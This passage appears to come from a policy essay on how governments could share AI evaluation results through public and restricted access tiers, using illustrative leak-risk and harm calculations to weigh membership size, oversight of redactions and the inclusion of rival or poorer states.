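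The risk of a leak also depends on how many people inside each institute know the secret. Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who each have a 99.5% chance of keeping it. The chance of a leak is then 92% if 500 of them know it and 39% if 100 do. (They give 60% for 100 people, which is roughly the chance that nobody leaks.) If these are yearly figures, an institute can stay within a 2% risk only if at most about four of its staff see the item.

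Material shared with several hundred registered researchers would almost certainly leak eventually. The researcher level should therefore hold only material whose leak would be no more than an inconvenience, such as test questions that would then need replacing.

Leaks aren't fully independent, however. Suppose all members store an item on the same secure platform. A flaw in the platform has a 1% chance of exposing the item, and each member's staff add another 1%. Each member alone still has a risk of about 2%, but the group's risk is about 4% with three members and 10% with ten, because each extra member adds staff but no new platform. However, one successful attack on the shared platform could expose everything the group has stored there.

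Members' security also varies. If nine members each have a 1% chance of a leak and a tenth has a 10% chance, the group's chance of a leak is about 18%, compared with about 9% without the tenth member. Inspecting members' computers may therefore reduce the risk more than setting a low limit on membership.

The right size also depends on how much harm a leak would do. Suppose that sharing an item with the three best-equipped institutes prevents 6 units of harm, and that sharing it with all ten prevents 8, because the other seven can do less with it. Subtracting the expected harm from leaks, at 2% a year per member, gives these results for one year:

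| Item | Harm if it leaks | Net benefit with three members | Net benefit with ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hacking tasks | 10 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Log of an attack on software in use | 30 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Training method that sharpens a model's knowledge of pathogens | 150 | −2.8 | −19.4 |

On these invented figures, all ten institutes should get the hacking tasks, three should get the attack log, and neither group should get the pathogen method. Sharing with ten stops being better than sharing with three once a leak would do more than about 16 units of harm. But if the members use the shared platform, sharing the attack log is worth 4.8 units with three members and 4.9 with ten, so there is no longer a reason to exclude the other seven. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the example shows why one membership list for all restricted material would be a mistake.

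### Objections to tiered access

The most serious objection to restricting results to small groups is that small groups miss errors. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing a subtle mistake, three readers will all miss it 86% of the time and ten will all miss it 60% of the time, while a hundred will almost certainly catch it. But each added reader also raises the chance of a leak, so a group can't become both very secure and very good at finding mistakes just by changing its size. It can find more mistakes without adding members if institutes repeat tests from scratch, which is much more likely to reveal a mistake than only reading the report. Member institutes should do this before a government acts on a restricted result. Even so, they will sometimes miss a problem that an outsider would have seen.

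Tiering could also shut out poorer countries. Governments with little to trade may never get into a restricted group, and Hersman expects the knowledge gap to widen between most states and the two leaders, the United States and Britain. The programme could admit an institute based on its security and staff, regardless of what it offers in return, much as the nuclear reporting system admits countries without reactors. Richer members could pay for secure computers and let visiting staff run tests. These measures would not get a small country into the partner level, so coordinators would have to warn it of any attack that threatened it.

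Officials are likely to classify too much, because they may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but will probably hear no complaint for hiding something harmless. Automatic review dates help because officials then have to do some work to keep an item secret. The programme should also publish how many items it holds at each level and how many appeals succeed. These rules won't bind a government that refuses them, and the American testing centre's long silence shows how much one government can withhold.

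Developers may call a failure hazardous when it is only embarrassing. A good remedy is to make them choose from a short list of reasons for withholding a passage and show the withheld passage to someone independent. California's list is useful, but it treats trade secrets and public safety as equally valid grounds and doesn't require an outsider to check the redactions. An international programme should label commercial and safety redactions separately. A developer could still keep its training recipe secret, but it could not present a commercial decision as a safety measure. Commercial secrets that are essential to judging a danger should go to an institute under a confidentiality agreement.

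Rivals will probably not join the restricted levels, and the programme shouldn't depend on their participation. China could still use and contribute to the public level, including reports on how models misbehave and how to monitor them. If a Chinese developer uses an American finding to stop its agents from attacking real hospitals, Americans are safer too. China may regard the restricted groups as an alliance against it, which is a harder problem. Publishing the membership rules and a summary of each restricted item would reduce that suspicion somewhat, but it would not persuade a government that sees any American lead as a threat.

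### One programme or several

Governments could put all four levels under a single intergovernmental body. Developers would deal with one organisation, institutes would use the same tests, and small countries would have a vote. But if each member had the same 2% yearly chance of a leak, a body with twenty members would have a 33% yearly chance of leaking anything that all of them could see. If it included both the United States and China, each would expect the other to study whatever it submitted, so both would probably submit only what they were willing to publish, and the restricted levels would hold very little.

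Hersman considers a fully joint centre too complex and slow to negotiate, even among allies, and prefers links between national centres. The links could begin between the American and British testing bodies and later include Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with both countries.

A public programme with smaller restricted groups is the better choice. Any country could join the public part, where members would agree on research questions, publish methods and compare results on models that everyone can access. The International Network could handle private tests, and pairs of governments could handle the most dangerous findings. In September 2026, the White House interrupted one of these two-country relationships when it asked companies to hold new models back from British testers, but work on open models and common methods could have carried on.

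Separate groups create gaps. Two governments might learn of an attack that threatens a third and fail to warn it, so members should accept a duty to pass on warnings, without the technical details. The restricted groups may also attract most of the money and the best staff, along with harmless research. Governments should therefore fund the public programme separately and require a reason before work moves out of it. They can start that programme before they settle clearances or export licences, since its members would share only what they would be willing to publish.
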